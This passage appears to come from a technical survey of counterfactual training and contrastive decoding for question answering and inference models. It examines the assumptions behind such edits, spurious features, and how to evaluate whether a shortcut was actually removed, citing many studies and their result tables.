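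Using a random passage in x′ did work better than context-aware decoding when Lee and colleagues added passages from four other questions to the prompt. It improved on plain sampling by an average of 2.5 points across counterfactual and ordinary passages, compared with 0.3 for context-aware decoding. This may be because removing all the text from x′ makes the contrast favour words from every passage in x, including the irrelevant ones.

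Lee and colleagues' own method, Accept-or-Repair, keeps a plain answer if its words occur in the passage and uses contrast to replace it otherwise. If the passage favours another answer, the method also rejects replacements that repeat what the model said without the passage. Keeping answers whose words occur in the passage prevents most of the damage that contrast does on ordinary passages, because the answers it ruins there are usually ones the passage already supported. The check matches words, so it suits short answers copied from a passage, but longer or reworded answers would need a different check.

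### When to train and when to contrast

Training is preferable when the search often returns irrelevant passages. A model can learn from examples to recognise them and then to abstain or use its memory, as the developer prefers. Contrast cannot make this distinction. Given the text about Jason Gerhardt, it would make his name a more likely answer because the passage itself makes it more likely. Training also adds no computation per question, which matters for a heavily used system. Yoran and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples and a few hours on one processor.

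Contrastive decoding makes more sense when the passages are reliably relevant and often contradict what the model learned, or when there is no suitable training data. Its strength can also be adjusted without retraining. However, it requires access to the model's token probabilities, and a strength that works for one model can fail on another. With the settings from the main experiment, context-aware decoding lowered OLMo-2-13B's average score from 68.6 to 60.1.

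Developers can also combine training with context-aware decoding. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* added AdaCAD, a form of this decoding that strengthens the contrast when the prompts with and without the passage lead to different predictions, and its trained models improved further. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, AdaCAD raised scores on counterfactual passages by only 3.2 points but left scores on ordinary passages essentially unchanged, so it is a cautious choice for a model that already follows its passages fairly well.

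## What the method assumes, and how each assumption fails

Replacing a context, deleting a fact and swapping a word each produce an altered input to compare with the real one. This comparison can test or improve a model only if six assumptions hold. A developer can check most of them before training.

### The edit changes one part and leaves the rest alone

The edit should be an intervention in the causal-inference sense: it should set a variable regardless of what would normally determine it and leave the other inputs unchanged. Setting the context to c, written do(c), differs from observing that the context is c, because an observed context also indicates which questions are likely to accompany it.

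Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, apply this distinction to a model's inputs. Their target was SHAP, a popular software package that scores how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. They separate the features of things in the world from the values that someone feeds into a program. A developer can feed in any question with any passage, however the two are related in the world. For a model f, the average output after setting the context to c is therefore

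E[f(Q, c)], with Q drawn from all questions

and not the average over only those questions that normally accompany c.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows why this matters. Suppose the question q and the context c are each 0 or 1 and always match in the data, and the model returns the question, so that f(q, c) = q. The context has no effect on this model. If one sets the context to 1 and draws only questions that normally accompany it, every question is 1 and the average output rises from 0.5 to 1, so the context appears to control the answer. If one draws from all questions, the average stays at 0.5, which correctly shows no effect.

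The same choice arises when replacing contexts in training. If the replacement image for "What colour is the banana?" is drawn given the question, it will show another banana, probably a yellow one. The new pairs then have the same distribution as the old ones, and the question predicts the answer as well as before. Only drawing the image from the overall distribution breaks the link between question and context, but this also produces odd pairs, such as a question about a banana with a picture of an empty street.

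Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object that shuffling a feature creates unrealistic combinations of values. Shuffling pregnancy status in medical data, for example, would make a model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In one of their simulations, the outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, learned roughly the right pattern where it had data, but its predictions depended on both features where it had none. Shuffling x₂ moved many points into those empty regions, so x₂ looked important. Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing the feature's replacement values conditional on the other features, or removing the feature and retraining the model.

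This need not contradict Janzing and colleagues, because the two papers address different problems. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) suggests overall sampling for explaining a model and conditional sampling for explaining the system it describes. Whether a trained model uses its context is a question about the model, so overall sampling fits. Hessel and Lee, whose additive projection also runs the model on mismatched pairs, cite Friedman (2001) and an earlier paper by Hooker (2004) in support of the same choice. Hooker and Mentch's warning still applies to interpreting the result, because a model's output on a kind of pair it was never trained on may be weak evidence of what it learned. Training on such pairs removes much of that difficulty. Training a new model without the context avoids mismatched pairs, but this is a partial-input baseline, so it measures the data rather than the original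 model.

Some causal methods rule out odd pairs. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) allows only interventions that produce combinations with a positive probability in the observed data. Under a strict reading, this rule would exclude pairing the question about Luther with the passage about immune responses.

Averaging over questions can also hide an effect. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally irrelevant if the distribution of the outcome stays the same whatever value the feature is set to. By this definition, the premise would be irrelevant to a model that relies on the code words Feng and colleagues planted in pairs of sentences. Each code word in the premise appears equally often with all three labels, so changing it leaves the overall distribution of predictions unchanged, even though every prediction depends on it. The attentiveness test avoids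 this mistake because it keeps each question fixed and compares the answers one by one.

The method assumes that an edit changes only the part of the input it targets. One can check this by comparing properties that should stay the same before and after the edit, such as input length and the number of passages. A longer replacement passage might push the question past the model's input limit. The edit would then have changed both the passage and the question, and one could not tell which change caused a new answer.

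### The new target is correct

The method assumes that the training target is the right answer to the edited input or, if training penalizes the old answer, that the old answer is now wrong. A clean intervention does not guarantee this, as the earlier table showed when its revenue was edited but its profit was not.

Hand checks of random pairs found that nearly all labels were valid for most text datasets, but only about 70% were valid for SNLI. These errors do more harm than random annotator mistakes because they form a pattern that a model can learn. A program that labels every random SNLI pair "neutral" makes the same mistake each time it is wrong, so the model can reach a low loss by learning that a man at a chalkboard and a person hiking are unrelated.

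Testing on more examples from the same program will not reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same errors. The model gets near-perfect accuracy on edited inputs but makes new mistakes on one type of real question, often yes/no questions. Testing it on a few hundred edited inputs with answers written by people would expose the problem.

### The model is not just reacting to a strange input

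The method assumes that if editing the input changes the model's answer, the change shows what the model learned to rely on. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why it may not. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then tests it by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in that training, so the model didn't learn any particular response to it. Its response depends largely on how the model started out, including the random seed, which is the number that fixes the random choices in training.

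Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a test that edits the input to show what the model learned from data, but that on an out-of-distribution input the result partly reflects accidents of training. They do not deny that the edit caused the change in output, since nothing else could have caused it in a single trained model.

Their remedy is to show the model altered inputs during training. For every example in a batch, they add a copy that keeps only 5 to 50% of the words, chosen at random, and give it the original label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points. It made BERT up to 22.9 points more robust to missing words on SNLI. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words, such as deleting them or replacing them with a mask symbol, which had been large for some models.

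The training also changed how important words appeared to be. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the deletions that most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. The most effective deletions they found lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models and by 31.6 in models trained on altered inputs. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to the strangeness of the inputs. Another possible explanation is that the training taught models to stay confident even when the evidence has been deleted.

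If an altered copy of a question-answering example loses its evidence but keeps its label, training on it rewards the model for guessing from whatever remains, which is the habit that counterfactual training should remove. Training on altered copies with their original labels therefore suits work on explanations better than work on spurious dependencies. Training on examples labeled "no answer" also makes altered inputs familiar to the model, but does not reward guessing. In both cases, the test measures the retrained model, and its results may not hold for the original.

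One way to check for strangeness is to train the same model with several random seeds. If the runs agree on real inputs but disagree on altered ones, the responses to the altered inputs probably depend more on chance than on the data. Similarly, in Hooker and Mentch's simulations, the estimated effects of a feature varied more between neural networks when that feature was strongly correlated with another. Agreement on altered inputs is weaker evidence that the responses come from the data, since all the runs may share the same built-in tendency.

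### Nothing gives the edited examples away

The method assumes that a model must compare the question with the context to get the edited examples right. If a simpler cue separates the edited examples from the real ones, the model may learn only that cue. Random pairing creates such a cue, as the eight pairs below show. The first four are real, and the last four recombine the same questions and passages. The counts include only exact word matches and exclude common words such as "the" and "after".

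| Question | Passage | Shared words | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Luther graduate? | Luther entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1505. | 1 | 1505 |
| Who patronized the monks in Italy? | Robert Guiscard supported monks who had fled to southern Italy. | 2 | Robert Guiscard |
| What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack? | After the Spanish attack, Fort Caroline became San Mateo. | 4 | San Mateo |
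| What does hypersensitivity damage? | Hypersensitivity is an immune response that damages the body's own tissues. | 1 | the body's own tissues |
| When did Luther graduate? | Robert Guiscard supported monks … | 0 | no answer |
| Who patronized the monks in Italy? | After the Spanish attack … | 0 | no answer |
| What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack? | Hypersensitivity is an immune response … | 0 | no answer |
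| What does hypersensitivity damage? | Luther entered the University … | 0 | no answer |

The rule "answer if the question and the passage share a word, otherwise decline" gives the right decision in all eight cases. Training on these examples therefore corrects a model that ignores the passage, but it rewards a model that looks for shared words and teaches it nothing more about when to decline.

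Under this rule, a model given only the passage "Luther entered the University of Erfurt in 1501" finds a shared word and answers 1501, when it should decline. If the passage is instead "The reformer received his master's degree in 1505", the model finds no shared word and declines, although it should answer. An extractive model that always had to return an answer could not have made this second mistake, so the training may have introduced it.

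Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model following this rule can pass their attentiveness test. T5-large may therefore have learned the rule, even though it scored almost perfectly on the test after training on random pairs.

*ALBERT* (2019), which introduced a smaller relative of BERT, gives direct evidence that random pairing can teach so little. One task in BERT's original training was to judge whether the second of two text segments followed the first or came from another document. *ALBERT* compares this with a task in which the wrong examples are two consecutive segments in reverse order. Reversing the order keeps every word, so a model cannot use the topic to spot a wrong example.

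| Task added in training | Accuracy, next or random segment (%) | Accuracy, right or reversed order (%) | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 78.1 |
| Next or random segment | 90.5 | 52.0 | 77.2 |
| Right or reversed order | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

The model trained on random segments reached 90.5% on its own task but scored close to chance on segment order. It had apparently learned to recognise a change of topic but little about how one segment leads to the next. The model trained on reversed segments did fairly well on both tasks and was the best of the three on SQuAD 2.0.

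Edits made by people leave cues to the label too. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) studied natural language inference examples that crowd workers had minimally edited to change the label. In the original examples, hypotheses with words like "not" were most often contradictions, and the edited examples strengthened that link. On MNLI examples where the hypothesis contained a negation but did not contradict the premise, models trained with the edited examples scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

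Adding more examples may not stop a model from relying on a weak, easy-to-learn feature. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) simulated training with counterexamples to such a feature. The models improved on inputs resembling the counterexamples, but those given fewer than 100,000 counterexamples still failed on inputs that contained only the stronger feature.

Researchers can look for cues by training a very simple classifier to tell real pairs from edited ones using only properties such as the number of shared words and the length of the passage. If the classifier succeeds, a larger model can use the same cue. To remove the word-overlap cue, researchers can choose wrong passages that share about as many words with the question as the right one does, and check these near-misses by hand.

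### The edit reaches the fault

An edited example corrects an unwanted rule only if the rule gives the wrong output on that example. Replacing the image can correct a model that calls every banana yellow, but substituting an unrelated passage cannot correct the word-counting rule, because the rule already gives the correct output, "no answer".

Counterfactual methods usually replace a whole part of the input, such as the passage, but a spurious dependency may involve words from two parts. Feng and colleagues found such a case in SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had got wrong. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the premise noun "camera". The label was "contradiction", probably because people in photo captions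 tend to smile at cameras.

Suppose a model given the full premise uses this rule. Replacing the premise also removes the word "camera", so the model's prediction may well change, and the model would seem to be using the whole premise. Training on the new pair would not teach it that the rule is wrong. A better edit keeps "camera" and changes the rest of the premise, for example to "A young boy sobs in front of the camera". The correct label is now "entailment", but the rule still gives "contradiction".

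The choice of which part to replace also matters. In an artificial dataset, Feng and colleagues replaced every premise with the name of the correct label. A model trained on this data can ignore the hypothesis. Such a model would look responsive if the premise were replaced, even though replacing the hypothesis would never change its prediction.

The simplest check is to write the suspected rule as a short program and run it on the edited examples. If the program produces the assigned targets, the examples cannot train the model out of using that rule. The method also assumes that the model has the fault, but high partial-input baselines are only what Srikanth and Rudinger call "agnostic warning signs" of one. If the model doesn't have the fault, training against it has the method's drawbacks without its benefit.

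### Training removes only what the model did not need

When an edit changes the target, the unchanged parts of the input become less useful for predicting it. Context resampling weakens the link between a question and its usual answer in this way, but the same mechanism can also weaken the link between the answer and evidence the model needs.

In one of Joshi and He's examples, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it, and changing "eating" to "drinking" turns the hypothesis into a contradiction. A model trained on this pair can classify both hypotheses from the verb alone. The pair doesn't train it to check the number of children, so it may then accept a hypothesis about three children.

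Joshi and He analyse this with a linear model in which some features are reliable and others are spurious. Editing all the reliable features and flipping the label gives the spurious features a weight of zero, as intended. But any reliable features the edit leaves unchanged also get a weight of zero.

Partial edits are worse than no edits if they cover too little of the reliable signal. Let m be the edited features' share of the total reliable signal, and suppose that the spurious features are as strong as the reliable ones in training but useless in the test. With the variances that Joshi and He assume, the squared distance from the ideal model's output averages 1/6 without edits and (1 − m) / (2(1 + m)) with them, so partial edits are worse when m is below one half. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, which does not seem to follow from their stated assumptions, but with either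 threshold, edits must cover much of the reliable signal.

They also tested this on real data by training RoBERTa on one type of edit at a time. For BoolQ, they replaced 683 of 9,427 training examples with edited ones. The table gives accuracy on several types of edited question, averaged over five runs.

| Edits in training | Word replaced | Negation changed | Phrase replaced | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
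| None | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 |
| Word replaced | 77.4 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| Negation changed | 63.2 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 72.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 70.0 |

Training on negation raised accuracy on negation by ten points but lowered it by two or three on replaced words and phrases, which could be chance. The broader edits helped everywhere. The losses were clearer on SNLI, where models trained on inserted words scored 55.0% on negation, while those trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69.3%. Including more types of edit while holding the amount of SNLI training data constant improved accuracy on MNLI, which suggests that varied edits help more than many similar ones.

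Counterfactual training can also make a model lose useful background knowledge. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) discuss the question "Who is the president of the U.S.?" The answer is Donald Trump if the context is the year 2019, but Josiah Bartlet if it is the first season of *The West Wing*. They say that a system given no context should return the most sensible fallback, which was Joe Biden when they wrote. Training that removes every link between the question and its usual answer would also remove this fallback.

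The example also shows the weakness of fallback answers, since "Joe Biden" became the wrong answer in January 2025. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend such answers as central to understanding language, but also recommend that models abstain or ask the user when the context is insufficient. As with retrieved passages, the right choice depends on what the system is for.

A model needs some background knowledge even when the passage is the sole authority. If a passage says that a match took place in Lyon and the question asks in which country, the model needs to know that Lyon is in France. A developer can test whether training has weakened the model's use of such knowledge by comparing its accuracy before and after training on a set of questions that require both a passage and common knowledge. Li and colleagues asked PaLM ordinary factual questions without any context, which tests whether the model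 still has the knowledge but not whether it still applies it to a passage.

### What counts as spurious

Deciding what a model should lose requires a definition of "spurious", and researchers disagree about it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. They argue that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. With two labels, this means that

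p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

for every feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a particular word. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive film review by itself, because the word can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. A model that relies on it has learned how often reviewers use the word in each way, which is different from understanding the review.

They show how easily people violate this condition. Suppose that annotators start from balanced data but reject a share r of the negative examples that contain a certain word. The share of positive examples among those left with the word is then 1 / (2 − r). If r is 10%, this share is 52.6%. With 100 examples, that is about 0.5 standard errors from 50%, well within the range of chance. With 10,000, it is 5.3 standard errors away. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it.

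Gardner and colleagues also conclude that, under strong independence assumptions, edits should in practice change the label half the time, whichever feature they alter, to remove such correlations. Edits to BoolQ questions changed the label at a median rate of 43%, and most words in the edited questions no longer predicted the answer. Edits to film reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals.

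This result applies to the edited examples alone. Training on each original together with an edited copy that has the opposite label balances the words they share, since each appears once with each label. The words that differ still predict the label. Edits that always change the label can therefore work well if the developer also trains on the originals.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that correlation is the wrong criterion. He uses a toy grammar in which each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective, as in "The pizza was not too greasy". The sentiment depends only on the negation and the adjective. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" is then correlated with the sentiment label, but the label is invariant to it, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi"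 in any given sentence never changes the sentiment.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose that these four sentences are equally common:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious. | positive |
| The pizza was not disappointing. | positive |
| The pizza was disappointing. | negative |
| The pizza was not delicious. | negative |

"Not" and "delicious" each occur once with each label, so neither word alone predicts the sentiment. But adding or removing "not" always reverses the sentiment. This dataset is ideal by Gardner and colleagues' criterion, yet a model that became invariant to "not" would mislabel one sentence in every pair that differs only by that word.

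Such a balance is rare. If people use negation in only 10% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones, 90% of the sentences containing "delicious" are positive. Gardner and colleagues would call that correlation spurious, though it arises only because people usually say things directly. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word will correlate with the label in real data, and that finding the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task. The correlation between "pizza" and positive labels is a good candidate for removal because it could easily reverse among other reviewers, whereas the correlation for "delicious" is unlikely to.

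Schwartz and Stanovsky raise a different problem for the strict view, which is that balancing single words still leaves pairs of words that a model can memorise. For example, a model that has learned "very good" as a positive phrase will misread "not very good". Balancing pairs as well would solve this, but if the label depends on exactly two features, as in the table of sentences, the model would have nothing left to learn.

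The most useful position for question answering lies between these views. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish features by how likely the label is to change when the feature is replaced, and how likely the feature is to produce the label when it is added to an example. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so the model should ignore it. The word "not" scores high on the first and low on the second, so the model needs it but should never rely on it alone.

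Word overlap, like "not", is real evidence but isn't enough on its own. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence reduces the overlap and usually removes the entailment. But "The doctor paid the actor" uses the same words and does not follow. The question in visual question answering is similar, since "banana" identifies the object to look for but should not determine the answer about its colour.

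A model should therefore still use shared words and the question. Training should keep such a feature fixed and vary the rest of the input so that the answer changes, as with a passage that mentions Luther and a date but not his degree.

Examples that keep the feature but change the answer also bring in other features that the model may not handle. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. It was right on 93.6% of the pairs from MNLI but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS sentences include passives and words like "probably" that are rare in MNLI, so part of the low score may reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than word matching.

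## Judging whether the dependency has been removed

After counterfactual training, a developer usually has a score that went up. That score could be evidence for any of four claims:

1. The model passes the kind of test it trained on.
2. It no longer uses the shortcut that the training targeted.
3. It does better on data unlike its training data.
4. It reaches its answers as intended, by combining the question with the context.

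None of the first three implies the next, so each needs its own evidence.

### Why a high attentiveness score supports only the first claim

T5-large scored 99.7% for attentiveness after training on randomly re-paired examples from MNLI, but it may have learned only to spot unrelated pairs. Its unchanged accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't rule this out, because the two sentences in nearly all real MNLI pairs share a topic.

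Elazar and colleagues used one sampling procedure to produce both the training and test pairs, so their evaluation is circular. Testing on new passages or names, as Welbl and colleagues did with a second list of entities, shows that the model has not just memorised particular ones. However, the model could still have learned a rule that works on every edit of the same kind.

### Less reliance does not explain better scores elsewhere

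Developers often test the second claim indirectly, by checking whether the model improves on other datasets. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) measured the two separately for extractive models trained on SQuAD.

They chose seven features that a model might exploit, such as the distance in the passage between the answer and the nearest word from the question. For each feature, they split the test questions into two groups at a threshold, for instance by whether the answer is close to a question word or further away. They then drew 800 questions from each group 100 times and scored the model on each draw. Their measure, prediction bias, is the low end of the better group's scores minus the high end of the worse group's, or zero if the ranges overlap.

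Some questions are harder for everyone, so Mikula and colleagues also compared SQuAD's human annotators with each other. Prediction bias for answer length was 12.5 points for BERT and 13.6 for people, so long answers are probably just harder to mark exactly. For word distance, the bias was 8.6 points for BERT and 0.3 for people, which is much better evidence that BERT uses a shortcut.

They then applied three remedies to BERT, one feature at a time. Resampling repeats examples from the rarer group. Learned-Mixin, the method behind LMH, trains the model alongside a biased one. Confidence regularisation makes the model less confident on examples that are easy for a biased model. The table shows results averaged over six features.

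| Remedy | Prediction bias | Exact match, harder group | Change in F1 on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 75.1 | – |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4 | −0.45 |
| Learned-Mixin | 2.3 | 71.6 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 76.1 | +2.33 |

Only the remedy that barely changed prediction bias improved results on other datasets. When it targeted word distance, F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points even though prediction bias rose from 8.6 to 9.7. Learned-Mixin reduced prediction bias the most, but it narrowed the gap between the easier and harder groups by lowering accuracy on both.

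One explanation is that the same shortcuts work on different datasets. On SQuAD questions, RoBERTa-large had an average prediction bias of 2.8 when trained on SQuAD, 2.5 when trained on Natural Questions and 9.0 when trained on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA figure comes mostly from answer length, which may be because the model tends to give short answers. Still, a model that keeps a shortcut can evidently do well on a second dataset where that shortcut also works.

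None of these remedies is counterfactual training, so the study doesn't directly test whether that works. It does show that a gain on other datasets is poor evidence that a model relies less on a spurious feature. Treating one feature also affected others. When Learned-Mixin targeted the similarity between question and answer, prediction bias fell by 2.6 points for that feature but rose by 3.0 for answer length and 2.2 for word distance.

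### A test that rewards the opposite of the training answers

VQA-CP was meant to test the third claim for questions about images by shifting the answer frequencies between training and test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out that the two sets of frequencies are roughly the inverse of each other, so a method can score well by avoiding answers that were common in training.

Teney and colleagues wrote a program that uses only the opening words of the question and ignores the image. It counts how often each answer follows each of 65 question openings in training, then picks an answer with probability inversely proportional to its count. If 90% of the answers to "Is there a" were "yes" and the rest were "no", the program would say "yes" 10% of the time. They also tested an ordinary trained model with its top answer always removed. The last two rows use the random-image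 penalty described earlier, with weight λ.

| Method | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | Held-out training data, yes/no | Held-out training data, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 79.45 | 55.66 |
| Inverted guessing | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 55.36 | 0.00 |
| Top answer removed | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 44.12 | 20.85 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 70.66 | 53.40 |
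| Penalty, λ = 12 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 64.22 | 50.46 |

Inverted guessing reached 83.25% on yes/no questions, only about three points below Zhu and colleagues' 86.53%, so most of their gain on those questions could come from the same inversion.

Open-ended questions, listed under "other", are much harder to answer by guessing. With λ = 5, the penalty raised the score on them by 2.0 points in the test and lowered it by 2.3 points on held-out training data. Teney and colleagues think this may be a real improvement, but the loss roughly cancels the gain. They also found that most researchers chose their settings by looking at test scores. Anyone who did that here would pick λ = 12, which has the best overall score but does worse than λ = 5 on open-ended questions.

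### Gains from meaningless cues

A method can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to its intended mechanism. Shrestha and colleagues studied HINT and SCR, two methods that train a visual model to be sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. Besides the human cues, they tried cues that pointed to irrelevant regions and random cues. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP v2, averaged over five runs.

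| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |

Statistical tests found no significant difference between the kinds of cue. This doesn't prove that they are equivalent, but the difference was only 0.2 points, compared with a gain of eight or nine, so the human cues probably account for little of the gain. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 70 and 76%, which suggests that all the versions worked by weakening the model's reliance on the usual answers. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues dropped the cues and trained the model to give every answer, right or wrong, a score of zero on 1% of the training questions, which resulted in an accuracy of 48.9%.

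They also checked the fourth claim by finding which region most affected each correct answer. For 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, that region was not among the three most relevant. The versions trained on irrelevant or random cues did even worse, so the human cues did improve which regions the models relied on, but the accuracy score didn't reflect this improvement.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that the experiments were unfair to these methods because, for many training and test questions, the model's image features lacked the relevant object. The usual way of matching cues to objects by position also marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant in the GQA dataset, when only 2.6 were. If half the "relevant" cues are wrong, they may do no better than random ones. These flaws are a good reason not to give up on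 the methods, but they don't explain why random cues helped. The original gains therefore still can't count as evidence that the model uses the image better.

Context resampling needs a similar control. A developer could penalise the old answer on a small share of examples while leaving the correct context in place. If the score rises as much as it does with unrelated contexts, replacing the context contributed nothing to the improvement.

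### Edited examples against the same number of ordinary ones

Adding edited examples also enlarges the training set, which usually helps by itself. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) separated the effect of the edits from the effect of more data in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on 1,700 SNLI examples, on the same examples plus people's edits of them (8,300 in total), and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples.

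On MNLI, training on the edited set worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the ordinary set of the same size. One probable reason is that the edited set was less varied. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because a minimal edit repeats most of its original. On a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged, the model trained on edits did worse than both of the others. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

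Joshi and He found that the benefit of training on edited examples shrinks with more data and better models. Training on edited SNLI examples gave better results on MNLI than training on ordinary ones only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. With the full edited set, BERT scored 60.2%, against 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0%, against 73.8%. Adding more edited BoolQ questions lowered F1 on another dataset.

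The best reply is that editing a question costs less than writing a new one. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) had crowd workers make small changes to BoolQ questions, and they estimate that an edited question costs $0.20 and a new one about $0.60. The price of 1,500 new questions therefore buys about 3,000 questions in clusters of one original and three edits. They report that at this cost ratio, training on these clusters made RoBERTa-large about 10% better on edits written by experts and about 5% better on yes/no questions from another dataset, MultiRC.

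When Khashabi and colleagues held the number of questions fixed, the advantage of edits disappeared on two of their three test sets, which agrees with Huang and colleagues. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether editing an example takes less effort than writing one. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people take about as long to do either, and if so, edits have no advantage. The argument that edits save effort is much stronger when a program makes them, since each example then takes almost no effort to produce and only the examples' quality and variety limit their value.

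Automatically generated edits have also done fairly well compared with real data. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* reports an F1 of 42.9 from training on 1,000 real biomedical questions. Adding 1,000 generated questions raised it to 44.6, while adding 1,000 real ones raised it to 45.9, so the generated questions gave more than half the improvement that real ones did. That method produced many wrong labels, which newer generators can reduce. *CATfOOD* (2023) puts the share of faulty examples at under 5% for questions and answers written by large language models, and at about 20% for the retrieval method.

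Another defence is that the edits teach a classifier to rely on the words that mark a review as positive or negative. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) added noise to those words. As the noise rose to 100%, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 79.9 to 75.9% on Yelp reviews and from 73.2 to 70.3% on Amazon reviews, as expected if those words carry the reliable signal. Joshi and He accept that people's edits pick out useful words, and object only that the edits cover too few kinds of them.

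Most of these comparisons use BERT-sized models. Kehelella and Dutta noted in October 2026 that counterfactual data for fine-tuning large language models had still received limited attention. Joshi and He's result for RoBERTa suggests that stronger models may gain less, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

### Edits of a kind the model has not seen

Testing on kinds of edit not seen in training separates the first claim from the stronger ones. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI examples, either all unedited or half originals and half edits of one type. The table compares accuracy on edits of that type with average accuracy on five other types.

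| Edits in training | Same type, ordinary data | Same type, edited data | Other types, ordinary data | Other types, edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words replaced | 75.2 | 79.7 | 72.2 | 67.5 |
| Words inserted | 74.9 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| Phrases replaced | 76.8 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 72.3 |

A developer who tested only the type of edit used in training would report gains of more than four points for the first two rows. On other types of edit, those models scored five or six points lower than models trained on ordinary data. Replacing phrases, a broader kind of edit, made little difference either way.

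*Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* reports the opposite for question answering. It divides generated questions into those that change the person or thing asked about (the reference) and those that change what is asked about it (the predicate). It measures consistency, the share of edited questions a model answers correctly among those whose original it also answered correctly. The last two columns use questions written by people, from Adversarial QA and from expert edits of Quoref, a dataset about tracking who or what a passage refers to.

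| Added to Natural Questions | Reference changed | Predicate changed | Adversarial QA | Quoref edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.7 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 44.9 |
| Questions on random passages | 60.1 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 44.8 |
| Reference changes only | 77.6 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 40.5 |
| Predicate changes only | 73.3 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 43.1 |
| All kinds of change | 76.2 | 66.1 | 64.5 | 48.9 |

Training on reference changes improved consistency on predicate changes by 6.6 points, and training on predicate changes improved consistency on reference changes by 8.6 points. This is the best evidence in question answering that the benefit can carry over to new kinds of edits. However, the same program generated both kinds of question, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its style. On human-written questions, training on one kind of change lowered consistency in three cases out of four.

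Using all kinds of change together raised scores on the two human-written sets by 1.2 and 4.1 points. The paper's text reports gains of 5 to 7 points for such sets, but its own table doesn't support that. A control that added the same number of examples with random passages did worse, so the amount of data can't explain the gain. Both sides of this dispute therefore recommend varied edits.

### Editing a suspected shortcut out

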